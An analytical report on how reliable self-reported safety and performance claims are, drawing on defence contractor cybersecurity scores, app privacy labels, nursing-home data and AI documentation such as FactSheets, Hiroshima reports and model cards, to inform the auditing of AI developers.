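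The developer might also report only the test with the 2 per cent result. Milgrom analysed a similar case, in which a seller has many pieces of data but the buyer can take in only a few. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. A buyer of the chatbot would therefore assume that attacks succeeded at least 2 per cent of the time in the other nine tests, which is true but does not reveal the 30 per cent. Even this inference requires the buyer to know that the other nine tests exist. Signs of selective reporting include an obscure test, unusual settings, or a different test from the one used for the previous model. The developer may also substitute a measure of something other than safety or accuracy. One vendor in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues answered a question about performance with the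 time its product saved on writing reports.

Finally, the developer could lower the standard it must meet. It could raise its limit from 5 to 35 per cent and report that the chatbot "meets our release policy". A reader can't detect this from the current policy alone, but can find the change in minutes by comparing it with an earlier dated version. If the developer overwrites old versions, the reader needs an archived copy.

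A company may have an innocent reason for using any of the last three methods, such as tightening a sloppy definition, dropping a broken test or correcting a limit that was too strict. Anthropic, for example, had good reason to stop relying on autonomy tests that had become too easy for its newer models. A buyer who notices a change can ask for the result under both the old definition, test or limit and the new one. A developer with an innocent reason can often provide both with little effort, so the buyer can learn more from an unexplained refusal than from the change itself.

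### When candour pays

A developer that expects to deal with the same customers again has something to lose from a misleading answer. Klein and Leffler (1981) developed the standard theory of this in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. Rasmusen (1989) summarises their model in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, explaining that sellers keep quality high because they want the profits they expect from future prices above the cost of supplying one more unit.

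Suppose a false yes would earn a developer €50,000 now, and the customer is worth another €100,000 in later profit if it stays. If the customer leaves whenever it discovers a lie, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of discovery is above one half. This incentive also requires that the customer be free to leave, which is difficult once it has built its own software around the developer's model, and that the later profit matter to whoever answers the question. It may not matter much to a start-up with three months of cash left, or to a salesperson whose bonus depends on this quarter.

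False answers about AI safety are especially hard to discover. A customer soon notices if a chatbot is slow, but may never learn that it lacks a safeguard against an attack nobody has tried. Reputation therefore gives a developer more reason to be honest about everyday performance than about protection against rare events, unless someone tests that protection.

Reputation can also discourage candour, because a company known for safety has more to lose by admitting a failure than one without that reputation. A developer benefits from candour only if customers judge an admitted weakness less harshly than one they discover themselves. If a buyer rejects every developer that reports a failed test, other developers learn not to report theirs.

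There is some evidence that companies do volunteer bad news. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that the standard disclosure models could not explain how often managers issue forecasts of bad results. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they reveal the news late. But investors see a company's earnings within months and can compare them with the forecast. The closest equivalent to these investors in AI is a large customer that buys repeatedly and runs its own tests after each purchase. A national ministry might be able to do this, but a small town buying its first chatbot probably could not.

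## What checks found when other industries graded themselves

Auditors and researchers have checked self-reports against independent evidence in American defence contracting, app stores, nursing homes and scientific publishing. Defence contractors are the closest match to AI developers because they answer questions about technical controls that the customer cannot see, and a good answer helps them win contracts.

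### A score over 110 requirements

The US Department of Defense relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. Since 2016, these contractors have had to meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. For example, they must encrypt sensitive data on portable devices and disable unused accounts.

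A contractor's score starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for each requirement it has not met. A requirement is worth five points if failing to meet it could let an attacker take over the network or steal data. The possible deductions total 313 points, so the lowest possible score is -203. A middling score can therefore look worse than it is. A contractor that meets 88 requirements scores 0 if the 22 it misses are worth five points each.

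DIBCAC (2020), the department's own assessment centre, explained in slides for contractors that the score gives almost no credit for partly finished work. If a company has encrypted 95 of its 100 laptops, its manager may think of encryption as done, but an assessor will deduct as many points as if the company had encrypted none. If the two disagree in this way about 20 five-point requirements, the manager could report a score of 110 where the assessor finds 10, so a large gap doesn't prove that the manager lied.

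The department has "low" confidence in a self-assessed score, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*. It has "medium" confidence once government staff have read the contractor's security plan and discussed it with the company. "High" confidence requires assessors to watch the controls working.

### Two contractors with near-perfect scores

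MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was -142. The company left the 104 in the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It admitted all this when it settled the case, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The consultant had found that 78 per cent of the 110 required measures, or about 86, were missing, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* (2025).

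The admissions leave unclear whether MORSECORP's staff believed the score of 104 when they submitted it. From 2018 until the month of the submission, the company had no consolidated written security plan for its systems, so they may have had little to base a score on. But from July 2022 the company knew of a figure 246 points lower, and its failure to correct the score over the next eleven months is much harder to see as an honest mistake. The settlement did not mention any breach, as Foley & Lardner point out, so the customer may have had no incident to make it doubt the score.

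LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, reported a perfect score of 110 on 13 October 2021. DIBCAC completed a medium-level assessment on 2 February 2024 and gave the company a score of -170. Both dates come from the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. LOGZONE settled without a finding of liability, and the government's claims remain allegations, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

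Lapsed controls are unlikely to explain the 280-point gap between LOGZONE's two scores. Some controls could have lapsed in the more than two years between them, but LOGZONE would have had to meet every requirement in 2021 and then abandon most of them. But a medium assessment can understate a contractor's security, because it relies heavily on the written plan and a company with working controls may describe them badly.

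These two cases are among the worst, so they are a poor basis for estimating how far off a typical contractor's score is. Prosecutors have good reason to pick cases with clear records and a large gap between the reported score and the true one. A contractor that reported 95 and deserved 70 would probably never appear in a press release. The cases do show that a near-perfect score can stay in a government database for years when the true score is near the bottom of the scale.

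### Looking for a typical error rate

Official audits do not provide a representative rate. The DoD Inspector General (2022) examined ten academic and research contractors. Five did not use automated controls to restrict removable media such as USB sticks, four did not disable accounts after long inactivity, two did not encrypt workstation hard drives, and one had no incident response plan. The auditors blamed the department's contracting officers, who had not verified whether contractors complied.

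Ten contractors are too few to represent 200,000. The audit also compared the contractors with the requirements in their contracts, not with the scores they had reported, so a contractor that honestly reported lacking a required control would still count as a failure. The 2026 GAO report covers the department's plans for checking contractors but has no estimate of how many scores were wrong.

*CyberAB September Town Hall*, a post on the blog of the compliance vendor Etactics, describes a DIBCAC slide comparing 16 contractors' self-assessed scores with the results of medium-level government assessments. The contractors gave themselves an average of 56 points, while the government gave them an average of -58.

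At least six of the 16 contractors must have overstated their scores, because the 16 gaps add up to about 1,820 points and no contractor can be off by more than 313. Most of them probably did, since if half had scored themselves correctly, the other half would have been off by about 228 points on average, nearly as much as MORSECORP. But if DIBCAC chose contractors it was already worried about, the gap among all contractors would be smaller.

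In a 2026 survey, 63 per cent of contractors that had been through a third-party audit said they had passed at the first attempt, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. A contractor presumably books an audit only when it expects to pass, so up to 37 per cent may have been wrong about being ready. Nearly all had paid an outside firm to help them prepare. Contractors that have never sought an audit may well do worse.

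CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defence contractors, commissioned that survey from the firm Merrill Research, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). Merrill questioned 302 contractors in May 2026. Their average self-reported score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89 to 65 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). In 2024 it had been 94 per cent.

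A contractor that prepares seriously for an audit may fix some controls, which raises its score, and learn how strictly an assessor will judge the rest, which lowers its confidence. Training had a similar effect on Kruger and Dunning's weakest students. The timing also fits this explanation, since Merrill asked its questions before the compulsory audits due that November. Less charitably, some contractors may have raised their scores to stay eligible for contracts without believing the new figures. Nobody checked the scores, so we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. CyberSheath also gains when contractors worry about their compliance.

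### Why the Pentagon suspended outside audits

These contractors were expecting audits under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. In its first phase, which began in November 2025, contractors assess themselves and affirm every year that they comply, so the score is an attestation. A second phase was to begin on 10 November 2026 and require third-party audits of contractors that handle certain sensitive defence information. The department suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, according to *About CMMC*, a page from its chief information officer.

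That officer, Kirsten Davies, said the main reason was the programme's prohibitive compliance costs, especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department also cited a shortage of assessors.

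GAO had anticipated the shortage in March 2026, when it found that the department had not documented how it would cope if private auditors could not meet demand. Only 92 audit firms were authorised in December 2025. If a quarter of the department's 200,000 suppliers had needed an audit every three years, each firm would have had to complete about 180 a year, or one every one and a half working days.

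The evidence on cost is less clear. In 2021 the department announced estimates ranging from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. In CyberSheath's survey, 53 per cent of contractors called their compliance budgets about right and 24 per cent called them more than enough. However, a survey of current contractors leaves out any company that had already given up defence work because of the expense.

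"Compliance cost" also combines two expenses: the auditor's fee and the cost of any controls the auditor would find missing. The contractor's agreement with the department already required those controls, and the contractor may have claimed to have them. An audit can therefore seem very expensive mainly because the contractor's earlier self-assessment was wrong. A regulator that hears complaints about the price of AI audits should ask how much of it is the auditor's fee.

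The department gave a task force 60 days to review the programme, with a final report due by mid-September (McGuireWoods, *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review*, 2026). Davies promised to publish the report (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*, 2026). By 9 September her office had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, more than half of which supported the pause. But the audit firms had asked how contractors would now prove that they follow the rules, and Davies said the department still had to resolve this (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026).

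In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). During the pause the department relies on self-assessments and government assessments of selected contractors. An assessment by government staff exposed LOGZONE's score, so a contractor with an inflated score still runs some risk of being caught.

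### App privacy labels

App developers also fill in a questionnaire about their own product. Since December 2020, Apple has required them to declare what data each app collects, and it displays the answers on a label in its App Store. Google introduced a similar section in its Play store in 2022. To check the answers, an outsider can install the app and record what data it sends, which is much easier than inspecting a defence contractor's network.

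In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) compared the privacy labels of 1,687 apps from Apple's German store with the data the apps sent. They put recognisable false data on a test phone, opened each app without interacting with it, and searched the network traffic for that data and for contact with known tracking companies. At least 276 apps, or 16 per cent, transmitted data that their labels did not declare. The true number could be higher, since an app may send much more once somebody logs in or buys something.

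*Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) found a far higher rate among almost 5,000 Android apps, concluding that 81 per cent misrepresented the data they collected or shared. The researchers built software that operated each app automatically, as a user might, and compared the app's behaviour with its declaration in Google's store.

The studies covered different stores, years and definitions, and one team used the apps while the other only opened them, so the difference does not show that Android developers are five times less honest. An error rate depends partly on how thoroughly the checker looks. When an auditor reports that 5 per cent of an AI developer's answers were wrong, readers need to know whether the auditor ran the system or only read its documentation.

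A third study shows why the choice of error rate matters. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps, of which 22 per cent declared that they collected no data. About 69 per cent of the apps in that group contacted a known tracking company the first time they ran, compared with about 90 per cent of the apps that declared some data collection.

The 69 per cent figure, which is equivalent to the unsupported-yes share, means that a user looking at a "no data collected" label was probably looking at a false one. The equivalent of the false-yes rate is much lower. Only about 18 per cent of the apps that contacted trackers had a "no data collected" label, assuming every other app in the study was labelled as collecting some data. Most developers whose apps tracked people did admit to collecting something, but accurate "no data" labels were so rare that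 false ones outnumbered them.

Some of these mismatched labels may be correct under the stores' rules, though they can still mislead a user who takes "collect" in its ordinary sense. Apple does not count data as collected if the developer and its partners keep it only as long as they need to answer the request. Researchers can see from network traffic that data left the phone, but not how long anyone kept it. Arkalakis and colleagues also found loopholes in Google's instructions that let developers leave out some practices.

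Many of the errors seem unintentional. Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed 12 iPhone developers for *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*. Some misread Apple's definitions, and some did not know what data the third-party code in their apps was collecting. Among the Android apps, third-party code was the most common source of undeclared data, although the developer's own code was the source in 41 per cent of cases.

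Errors that make a developer look worse also suggest confusion. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) studied the declarations of 1.1 million Android apps and found signs that developers declared too much as well as too little. A developer trying to look good would have no reason to declare data it does not collect, though a cautious one might do so to avoid trouble. Some developers may still misreport deliberately.

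### Nursing-home staffing

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, gives each nursing home a star rating that depends partly on how many nurses and aides it has. For years the staffing figures came from a form that each home filled in at its annual inspection, covering the previous two weeks. In 2018 Medicare replaced this self-report with daily figures from the payroll records that homes keep to pay their staff.

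The journalist Jordan Rau compared the two sets of figures for more than 14,000 homes in *"It's Almost Like a Ghost Town." Most Nursing Homes Overstated Staffing for Years* (2018). Seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, and the average decrease was 12 per cent. For the other three in ten, the figures stayed the same or rose. Families choosing a home could not tell which figures to trust.

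Part of the gap may come from the two-week period that the form covered. In *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) found from the payroll data that staffing rose around the time of the annual inspection, fell afterwards, and was much lower at weekends. A home could therefore report its staffing for those two weeks accurately and still make the year look better than it was. If managers added shifts because they expected the inspectors, the reporting would be strategic even though every number was accurate.

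The definition of an hour worked may account for some of the rest, because the payroll system excludes meal breaks. If a home had previously counted a half-hour break in every eight-hour shift, the change would lower its figure by about 6 per cent, roughly half of the average decrease, with no change in care. Some homes may also have invented staff, but the comparison cannot show how many did.

Payroll records are not fully independent either, since the homes submit them. But they are harder to falsify, because they have to match what the home paid its workers and government auditors can check that they do. Medicare also gives the lowest staffing grade to any home that fails to submit the data. The theory of unravelling requires people to be sceptical when a home withholds information, and this rule builds that scepticism into the grade, so families do not have to draw the inference themselves.

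Nursing homes also left bad events out of their own reports. *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) used hospital bills to identify 150,828 falls that had seriously injured residents, and found that the homes had reported only 57.5 per cent of them. A home with few reported falls might have been safe or might have left falls out, and its published rating would look good either way. The study could identify the unreported falls only because hospitals had billed Medicare for treating the injuries.

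### A checklist tested in a randomised trial

In the other cases, developers, contractors or homes had to report something, and someone later checked the answers. A trial in scientific publishing instead tested whether asking for a self-report improves the work it describes. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal research should tell its readers, such as how the scientists chose the number of animals and whether they assigned the animals to groups at random. Many journals endorse the guidelines, but authors often ignore them.

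*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines (IICARus)* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial, which randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE into two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to complete an ARRIVE checklist and handled the other manuscripts as usual. Two trained reviewers then independently compared each accepted paper with a detailed version of the guidelines. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know which group a paper was in.

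No paper in either group met the guidelines in full. Full compliance was a very demanding standard, so the results for individual parts of the guidelines are more informative. Only one part improved, the description of how the animals were housed and cared for, which was adequate in 52 per cent of papers without the checklist and 74 per cent with it.

This study has the best design of the group for showing cause and effect, because it randomly assigned who had to fill in the form. It measured the effect on the papers, not the accuracy of each checklist answer, so it does not provide a false-yes rate. The likely reason for the disappointing result is that authors could complete the form without changing the paper much, and the request was not strictly enforced. Reporting of housing conditions may have improved because those details are easy to add at the last minute, whereas an author who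 did not assign animals at random cannot fix that after the experiment.

An AI developer that fills in a form just before release is in much the same position. It can add a missing paragraph about intended uses in an afternoon, but if it never tested the model for a dangerous capability, it would have to delay the release to do so. The trial therefore weakens the argument that questionnaires are worthwhile because companies learn from answering them. It does not refute that argument, because a company that sees the questions a year in advance has time to act on them.

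### How far these results apply to AI

The defence evidence applies most directly to questions about protecting model weights. An AI developer that says only authorised staff can copy its weights is making a claim about access controls, accounts and encryption, the same subjects that contractors misjudged. Frontier developers have more money and larger security teams than a small machine shop, so they may misjudge these subjects less often, but a start-up selling a chatbot to a town has resources closer to the machine shop's.

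The scoring problem is likely to be worse for most other AI questions. The defence department published 110 requirements, each with a weight, and a rule that half-finished work earns almost no credit. Contractors' scores still differed widely from their assessors'. A question about whether an AI developer "conducts adversarial testing" comes with no such rule, so an honest developer and an honest auditor have even more room to disagree.

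Privacy labels are a good comparison for AI questionnaires when a company has to answer for components it did not build. Some app developers did not know what the outside code in their apps was sending, and the AI vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues studied had a similar problem with the models they built on. Such vendors need either the information from their suppliers or permission to answer "we don't know".

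Buyers can check some claims about an AI system as easily as claims about an app, by recording what a chatbot sends over the network or trying the attacks that its filter should block. But running the finished system will not reveal who can copy the weights, what the developer left out of its test report, or how an unreleased model behaves inside the company. The nursing-home example is more useful for these questions, because the regulator found a record that the companies had to keep anyway. Access logs and dated records of test runs could serve the same purpose in AI, as automatic monitors do for factory pollution. They would help less with rare disasters, because nothing like the hospital bills exists until a disaster has happened.

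These error rates can't be applied to AI developers. The 16 per cent, 69 per cent and 81 per cent all come from questions about data collection, and even within that subject they vary with the wording of the claim and the effort of the checker. A regulator that needs a false-yes rate for AI developers will have to check a sample of them. There are so few frontier companies that it may be able to check them all. The Pentagon was short of auditors because it had to cover many thousands of contractors, whereas a frontier regulator would need a small number of highly skilled people, who may be just as hard to find.

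Developers' answers about AI models also go out of date faster. A contractor's CMMC self-assessment is valid for three years if the contractor affirms each year that it still complies. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, and an answer about the first may be wrong for later ones.

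## What AI questionnaires and model documentation disclose and omit

Studies of completed AI questionnaires and model cards mostly measure what developers left out, because few researchers have had the access needed to check the answers. There is therefore fairly good evidence on omissions but little on false answers.

### Vendors' answers to American cities

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks AI vendors to complete its FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and testing. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed forms, and vendors must submit one to join. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, so each city has to judge the answers for itself.

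Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, to score each form out of three for how much it disclosed on four subjects.

Vendors were best at explaining what their systems were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top mark on intended use. On training data, seven forms got the top mark, ten the middle one and 22 the lowest. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Vendors that gave better answers named the kind of data, such as cities' old permit files, but rarely said which cities had supplied it.

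Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although the FactSheet asks for them. Eighteen of these named a metric without giving a number. For example, a vendor might write that it tracks the share of words its transcription tool gets wrong, but not give that share. Vendors that did give a number often did not describe the test. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which means little to a buyer who doesn't know what the questions were or who marked the answers. No vendor reported a test on a public dataset, so outsiders could not easily repeat the tests.

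The researchers did not try to infer from the forms why vendors had left things out, and they marked the forms only on how much each vendor disclosed. The marks therefore don't show whether a vendor's statements are true or how well its product was tested. The same is true of scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates large developers on what they disclose.

In the interviews, vendors described the FactSheet partly as advertising, since a city may first come across a product in the registry. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Vendors also withheld their methods, such as how they write instructions for a model, because they saw these as a competitive advantage. Those that had built on another company's model often didn't know the answers. None of these reasons requires dishonesty, so penalties for false statements would do little to fill the gaps.

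Officials also wanted different things from the form. A finance specialist in one city wanted to know how the AI would solve the city's problem and had no interest in how it worked. Others wanted the details about training data that most vendors had left out.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. That answer proves very little, but a city can follow up by asking who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a vendor that had answered as best it could because it trusted the agency not to use the questions as a trap. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality based on its FactSheet alone, and expect cities to need audits, pilots or tests as well.

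The advice to hold follow-up conversations with vendors is good for cities that have the staff to do so. The evidence that these conversations improve disclosure is weaker, since it comes from interviews with people who were already involved in the coalition or evaluating AI for an agency. The researchers did not measure how much more vendors revealed when a city followed up. Other cities also don't benefit from an answer given in a meeting unless somebody adds it to the form.

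### The Hiroshima reports

Much larger companies left similar gaps in their reports under the voluntary Hiroshima framework, which the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, created for the G7. In their Brookings Institution analysis *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025 and surveyed 110 people, including researchers, developers and policymakers.

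The first version of the framework had 39 questions and set no length for the reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on particular models, and ten did both. A reader who compared two companies' answers about testing could therefore be comparing a general policy with the tests of a single model.

Most organisations did not clearly separate measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. This can mislead readers more than a blank answer would, because they may take a planned control for a working one. Companies also described their red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results.

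Companies left out details partly because many of the questions asked only whether an organisation did something, and they could truthfully answer yes. On privacy, for example, they tended to confirm that they had policies but said little about how they kept personal details in the training data from leaking.

The companies under the most public scrutiny did not always give the most detail. Some developers of large models pointed readers to system cards and safety frameworks on their own websites instead of answering in the report. About a third of all the reports relied heavily on links. A company can edit or delete a linked page, so later readers may not be able to tell what it originally reported.

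The OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026. According to OECD (2026), the new version is simpler for small firms to complete and distinguishes between companies that develop models, build applications or use them. The form has 31 numbered questions, many of which combine tick-boxes with space for a description.

Tick-boxes make omissions easier to see. The question about how an organisation finds risks lists 17 practices, so a reader can see at once if a company has not ticked, for example, red teaming by independent outsiders. But a tick does not show how many of the company's models the outsiders tested.

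One question, about controls on AI agents (systems that can plan and act on their own), includes the option "Not currently implemented", so a company can admit that it lacks a control as easily as it can claim one. The form's other lists of practices offer at most "Not applicable", which a company without the practice could not honestly tick.

OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published in December 2026, gives early results from the new structure. It covers 31 reports, 26 of them from organisations that build or use AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Eight described assessments that covered both the model and the tools and data an agent could reach. The six that reported no specific practices may have none or may not have mentioned them, but readers can now at least identify those six and ask them.

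The 31 organisations submitted their reports between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. By the launch, more than 50 had pledged to report. Companies can report at any time, so some may still do so, but for now the number of pledges overstates how many have reported.

Version 2.0 did not add outside checking. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that an organisation must attest that its information is true to the best of its knowledge, so an honest mistake does not breach the attestation. OECD staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not verify the substance. They can remove an organisation from the public list if its information turns out to be untrue, though someone else would probably have to discover this. Bogen and colleagues had recommended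 telling readers which parts of a report had been independently audited, by whom and with what findings, but the new form has no question about this.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) is the largest count of omissions in AI documentation. It covers model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 74 per cent of the cards had a section on training, but only about 17 per cent had one on limitations and 15 per cent one on evaluation. The website has grown enormously since the researchers collected their data, so these shares may be out of date.

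Training was the best-documented subject on Hugging Face but one of the worst-documented on the FactSheets. This may be because a training section on Hugging Face can consist of technical settings, which common software tools write into the card automatically. Developers filling in a FactSheet are asked where the data came from, which takes more effort to answer and may be commercially sensitive. A limitations section also takes effort, since someone has to look for the model's weaknesses and be willing to publish them.

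The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were poor or missing, and found that the new cards were moderately associated with more downloads. If cards do attract users, developers have a reason to write them, but less reason to make them accurate, because few people who download a model will verify what its card says.

### A hospital tests a vendor's figures

A number in a vendor's document may not hold for the buyer, even if the vendor calculated it correctly. The best-known example in medical AI is a model for predicting sepsis sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic told hospitals that the model's area under the curve was between 0.76 and 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than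 to one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert level examined, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which a patient developed sepsis.

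Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning the alert threshold would have changed the numbers of alerts and missed cases, but not the area under the curve, which does not depend on the threshold. Retraining the model on the hospital's own patients could have raised the area under the curve, and Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to retrain it this way.

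Epic's figures may have been right for the patients and the definition of sepsis it used, and the study does not show that Epic misreported them. But a hospital that used them to predict the model's performance on its own wards would have been badly wrong, and it could have discovered this only by running a test. The vendor that reported 90 per cent accuracy on its FactSheet may also have been truthful, but its model could still perform much worse for a city that relied on the figure. One hospital's result from 2021 is weak evidence about today's medical models, but a vendor can still report a figure from favourable test data.

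### AI missing from government lists

US federal agencies must publish lists of their own uses of AI. These agencies mostly use AI rather than develop it, but their lists are among the few AI self-reports that an official auditor has checked. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed lists from 20 civilian agencies, which reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and found gaps or errors in 15 of the lists.

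Most of the problems in US agencies' AI inventories were omissions. Thirteen agencies left out required details, such as whether a system was already in use, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*. Two agencies listed uses that they later decided were not AI. MeriTalk reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one.

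GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the IRS's internal list of AI uses, which had 126 active entries in June 2025. It found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, an omission that anyone with access to the list could have found.

Uses missing altogether were much harder to find. The auditors discovered some by reading other documents and interviewing officials. The IRS had not listed the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, or several tools that its criminal investigators used to gather information online.

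The officials responsible for the ID.me contract said they had not known that the company was using AI. Others knew about the agency's AI rules but did not realise that these covered contractors' tools. Both are honest mistakes, but officials in the criminal investigation unit also said they might have left tools out to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. That would be a deliberate omission, though not necessarily an improper one, and readers could not tell from the list whether a tool had been left out deliberately or through ignorance.

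Changing definitions caused some of the confusion. Two federal laws define AI differently, as GAO noted in 2023. Government guidance also required agencies to list every regression model, a basic statistical tool, in 2023 but not in 2024. An agency's list could therefore shrink in 2024 even if its software had not changed.

The IRS suspended its reviews of new entries in early 2025 after staff cuts, and its officials said they would rather receive a partial entry than none. Strict completeness rules might have produced better entries, but they might also have led some teams to delay reporting their systems. An agency can accept a short first entry and set a deadline for the rest, provided that someone has time to follow up.

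GAO's work gives no omission rate because nobody knew how many AI systems the IRS had. An IRS procurement official said the agency had not yet examined thousands of contract documents. Those documents might help auditors estimate how many entries are missing, much as hospital bills revealed falls that nursing homes had not reported.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law specifies the main statistic, the impact ratio, whereas a vendor completing a FactSheet can choose its own measure. The impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. For example, if a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the impact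 ratio for women is 0.8.

Few employers published the required documents, however. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers may have been complying with the law. Some may not have used any automated tool. The law also covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An employer that concludes its managers make the real decisions can choose to publish nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that uses no tool or ignores the law. The EU requires developers that claim an exemption from its high-risk rules to register and state which condition for exemption they rely on, but New York gets no equivalent record from employers that consider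 themselves outside the law.

The city's own enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. The city department responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, according to a report published in December 2025. The difference makes the department's finding poor evidence that the other 31 companies complied. The 17 potential violations are unproven, and one company may account for several, so they do not show that more than half of the companies broke the law.

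The department relied mainly on complaints, which works poorly for this law because a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved. People who did want to complain could also have trouble reaching the right office. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, three-quarters were misdirected. The city could therefore infer very little about employers' compliance from a low number of complaints.

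## How frontier developers' own reports compare with outside findings

The Michigan hospital could check Epic's sepsis figures because it had pat records to run the model on. Some of a frontier developer's figures are even easier to check, because the test questions are public and anyone can pay to use the model. Outsiders have a much harder time examining a developer's promises about its own conduct and its judgements about whether a model is dangerous.

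### Re-running a science test

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, ran leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It then compared its results for one model from each of eight companies with the scores the developers had announced. Epoch's own measurement error could explain every gap. Epoch took this as a sign that developers rarely exaggerate their scores systematically.

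Seven of the eight companies had reported their own scores. Mistral had not published one for its model, so Epoch used a score from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. That score was 2.7 points lower than Epoch's own.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Score when re-run (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
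| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | -0.2 |

Six of the seven developers reported higher scores than Epoch did, and across all seven the developers' scores averaged 1.1 points higher. If each developer's score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, six or more would fall above it about 6 per cent of the time. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that developers tend to report favourable numbers.

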